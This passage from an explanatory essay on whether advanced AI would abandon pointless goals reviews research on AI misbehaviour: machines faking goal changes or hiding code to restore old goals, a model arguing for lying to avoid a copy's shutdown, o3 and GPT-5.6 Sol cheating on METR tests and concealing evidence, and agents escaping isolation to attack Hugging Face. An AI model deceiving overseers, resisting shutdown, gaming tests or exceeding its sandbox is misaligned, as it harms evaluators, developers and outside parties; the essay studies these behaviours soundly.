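This could protect people even after the engineers lost the power to switch the machine off, because the machine would then have a reason to preserve its new goal. But it would protect people because they had controlled the switch, not because they were valuers. An unconscious rival that controlled the switch could make the machine care about titanium cubes instead.

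The machine would also prefer the smallest concession its engineers would accept. If they were satisfied with a goal that counted energy only while somebody was alive, it could store 99 units and keep one person alive. It would do better still by fooling them into thinking it had changed its goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might change the goal but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old one.

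Even a sincere change might not last. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and each adopt a goal giving equal weight to both products. They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it accepted each change willingly. A machine that had come to care about people could bargain that concern away in the same way, unless its new goal also stopped it from making such deals.

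A machine's rivals affect how much of its goal it would give up. If many evenly matched machines were struggling to survive, Miller and colleagues expect each to abandon almost all of its original goal for one that made the others treat it better. People would be protected only if caring about them helped a machine deal with its rivals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else, like the one that encloses the Sun, wouldn't need to please anybody. Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis applies fully to such a machine.

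Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence would eventually stop of its own accord. The example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. It gets a higher score for putting the tiles in order with fewer moves. If it could rewrite its scoring rule, it could give every arrangement an infinite score. No solution could beat that, so it would have no reason to move a tile. Menezes thinks a superintelligence could get around any safeguard its human designers put on its utility function, so it too would make this change and become inert.

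Miller and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning. A program whose goal is to put the tiles in order can predict that rewriting the rule would leave them scrambled. If it rewrites the rule anyway, its designers were mistaken about its goal, which must have been to make a stored number as high as possible. Similarly, a machine that wants energy gains nothing by tampering with its energy meter. A machine that only wants a high reading might tamper with the meter, but if it cares how long the reading lasts, it may first want to remove anyone who could reset the meter.

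Even if Menezes is right, people are safe only if the machine becomes inert before it kills them. The machine would be dangerous from the time it reached human-level intelligence until it learned to defeat its safeguards, so stronger safeguards would prolong the danger. It might also start an evolutionary process before it stopped, and Menezes expects machines that evolve to put their own persistence above everything else. If the machine did stop, it would not be because it had noticed that its goal was worthless. Menezes's argument also applies to a machine designed to look after people, which would rewrite its utility function and stop looking after them.

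## What current AI systems do when they know what a task is for

The machines in these arguments are imaginary, but researchers can study existing AI systems. They can observe whether a system that can state the purpose of its task acts on that purpose, and whether arguments change what it pursues.

No published experiment seems to have presented the argument from valuers to an AI system. The closest example may be an exchange in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) about whether a language model should lie to stop people from shutting down a copy of it. The model arguing against lying found it paradoxical that its opponent claimed to be more useful to people by staying in operation, yet proposed to deceive them and override their wishes. The opponent described its primary objective as "continued existence and growth" and called the refusal to lie "ultimately self-defeating".

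Each accusation depends on an objective that the other model may not have. Lying to people defeats the aim of doing what they want, but not the aim of continuing to exist. A model that refuses to lie may lose its copy, but that is a failure only if the copy's survival was one of its aims.

A direct test could adapt the design of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). The goals in that study range from finishing a weekly status report to avoiding permanent replacement by a newer model. The harmful actions range from interrupting an internal test service for ten minutes to sending a company's model to an unauthorised outsider. An experimenter could add an argument that the goal would be worthless if the model protected it by doing harm, then see whether the model did less harm.

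### Models that know they are cheating

Much of the evidence about how AI systems treat a task's purpose comes from reward hacking, where a system scores well by unintended means. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's programming and research tasks. In one case, o3 submitted the answer that the scoring system had already computed.

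In one set of tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in another set, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked, or because the tasks were harder. On one task in the second set, o3 cheated in every run.

METR thinks o3 often knows what a task is for, unlike a video-game program that circles forever to collect points. After o3 had produced one of its plans for cheating, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted in those cases. These different answers also suggest that o3 wasn't just answering "no" to any question that sounded like an accusation.

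METR then tried adding four different instructions to one task, running the model 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions said that it was helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it cheated in 14 runs out of 20. METR cautions that this story was rather contrived, and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. (They did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

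*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test of five models, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often when told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five models could probably have explained what the tasks were for, so something else must have caused the differences, perhaps their training.

A test score is useful to the tester only if it reflects the ability being tested. A model that cheats raises its score but makes the score useless, just as the energy machine makes its energy useless by removing everyone who could use it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and current models can often describe the problem themselves.

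The problem has since become serious enough to spoil some measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

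METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how cheating is counted, and how it should be counted depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but this leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

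METR counts both exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating, so the cheating rate alone doesn't show how often the model knew it was doing something wrong. But METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI described to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This concealment suggests that the model didn't think it was doing what people wanted.

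### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into a target program through a particular weakness. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined why.

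The agents already had a way to produce the answers the test asked for. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained those answers, but the agents believed that an automated scorer would, and many hoped to learn about this scorer from material at Hugging Face.

METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 per cent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because METR had little time to check the labels and often found it hard to tell the two motives apart.

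The agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and METR found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of some data because it would have manipulated a real person. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did.

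These cases count against the idea that a system that understands a purpose will act on it. But they don't directly test the argument from valuers, because the purpose belonged to the people who set the task. The argument applies to a machine that finds its own objective worthless, and nothing suggests that these agents found a passing score worthless.

### Telling a model that a shortcut is allowed

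What a model understands about a task can affect its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) discusses models that learned to misbehave in one narrow way and then misbehaved in many others. In the original experiment, researchers trained a model to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

The researchers also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't show the wider misbehaviour. A possible explanation is that a well-meaning assistant could have written the code for a class, so learning to write it didn't push the model towards being malicious.

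In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar effect in the training that the AI company Anthropic uses for its own models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour that usually came with learning to reward hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which tells the model that cheating will help the developers because one important purpose of the training is to find out where cheating is possible.

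Some of the protection may come from tying the bad behaviour to particular words, although the obvious interpretation is that a model learns something different from a shortcut when it understands that people are happy for it to take one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles with a prompt that pointed to a loophole. The models exploited it nearly every time during training, but almost never once the researchers removed that part of the prompt. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and hadn't become deeply ingrained.

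Dubiński and colleagues found more direct evidence that wording matters. They retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The GPT-4.1 model trained this way gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were harmful on average. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with or without the note.

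In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Afterwards, most of the models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler without a triggering prompt. When given the original instruction, they did so almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. This suggests that the models were not responding to what the instruction permitted, because forbidding the behaviour should then have discouraged it.

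The Hitler answers came from outside the model, whereas Anthropic's models probably learn from answers they produce themselves. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to this when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After that training, an instruction with the opposite meaning had no harmful effect. With the exact training instruction, the model still gave harmful answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent when the wrong answers came from another model. So an instruction's meaning may matter more in Anthropic's training than in the Hitler experiment, but its wording probably still has some effect.

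How researchers convey information to a model also matters. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training a model on synthetic documents, a method for giving it particular beliefs, doesn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that follows from reward hacking.

In all these experiments, context changed what training did to the model. None of them involved a trained model giving up a goal because it saw that the goal was pointless. If engineers explained during training that energy was for people, they might get a machine that cared about people, but this would not help with a machine that had already learned to care only about energy.

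### Whether arguments change a model's goal

Language models sometimes abandon their goals after training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each model then received news articles and emails from staff and investors in favour of the other goal, but no orders to change.

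The researchers measured goal drift by comparing how each model invested with and without this pressure:

$$\text{drift}=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the model puts into suitable companies when nobody argues with it, and $\phi_e$ is the share when somebody does. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. (If the share rises, the researchers record zero.)

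With ordinary instructions, models told to maximise profits had drift scores of between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The models may have given up profits more readily because of values they had picked up in training, but they drifted from both goals. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal". The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

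Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the record got longer. A model that has bought several oil companies may buy another because it is repeating its earlier purchases, rather than because the arguments persuaded it in the ordinary sense.

Later work supports this suspicion. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the goal of maximising profits and put them under similar pressure for 30 rounds. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which was also in the earlier study, showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 rounds. Several continued its mistakes, including models that had just resisted every argument for making them.

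The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

Menon and colleagues also gave models a temporary goal as a means to their real one. The models had to reduce emissions until the fund passed a threshold, then go back to maximising profits. In a long version of this test, again started by GPT-4o mini, most of the newer models recognised the real goal. They put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the green ones they already held. This is a mild form of the miser's mistake, since part of the fund stayed in green companies after holding them had stopped serving any purpose.

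In one of their experiments, a model sets the order in which an emergency department treats patients, and is instructed to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients have a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round, and messages from the hospital's administration press the model to treat the sickest first, which comes close to a moral argument. The study counts giving in as drift, though most people would think the model had improved. The results are preliminary evidence that the findings about investment funds apply more widely, although the effect of another model's bad example varied greatly between the two settings.

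An agent in the Hugging Face incident agreed to give up its task after other agents urged it to. It had a large budget left but expected the scorer to disqualify it because it had already seen an improperly obtained answer. The others wanted it to end its run early as an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked and help other agents cheat. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero", and agreed. By METR's account, it agreed because it thought its chances of passing were poor, not because it thought passing was pointless. METR couldn't determine how the experiment went.

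### Whether today's systems are maximisers

An optimiser with a fixed goal wouldn't drift because it had read emails from investors, or copy another model's mistakes. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models don't seem to be maximisers of any kind. The models learn mostly by imitating human writing, so their goals tend to resemble human ones. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine such a model endlessly recounting a pile of paperclips and consuming the world to make sure of the total.

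Salib and Goldstein are less confident about reasoning models, which are trained further with rewards for correct answers to problems a computer can check. This training resembles that of game-playing programs that find strange but effective strategies, and they think it could make the models less human-like. The reward hacking that METR found in o3, a reasoning model, fits this worry. METR attributes such behaviour to training that reinforces whatever earns a high reward.

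o3 was probably not maximising reward when it cheated on METR's tests, because its scores there earned it no reward. METR thinks o3 had learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. The Hugging Face agents don't look like simple maximisers either. Many shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some risked failing their own tasks to help others.

In *Can current LLMs be trusted to produce paperclips safely*, a language model plays a computer game in which its "ultimate goal" is to produce paperclips as fast as possible. That instruction isn't enough to explain why a model would play ruthlessly. It could do so because it has adopted the goal or because people usually play games to win, and it might behave differently in a real factory.

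The evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to the machine that encloses the Sun. Today's models can describe what a task is for and still work against that purpose, but their goals are too unstable to show what an ideal optimiser would do. This instability gives little support to the argument from valuers, because the models in these experiments changed their behaviour for reasons that had little to do with whether their goals were worth pursuing.

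Better evidence would require a way to tell whether a system has goals and what they are. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it stores a goal and keeps it stable, or only behaves as if it had one. If such tests worked on large language models, they might show whether o3 wanted a high score or just cheated out of habit.
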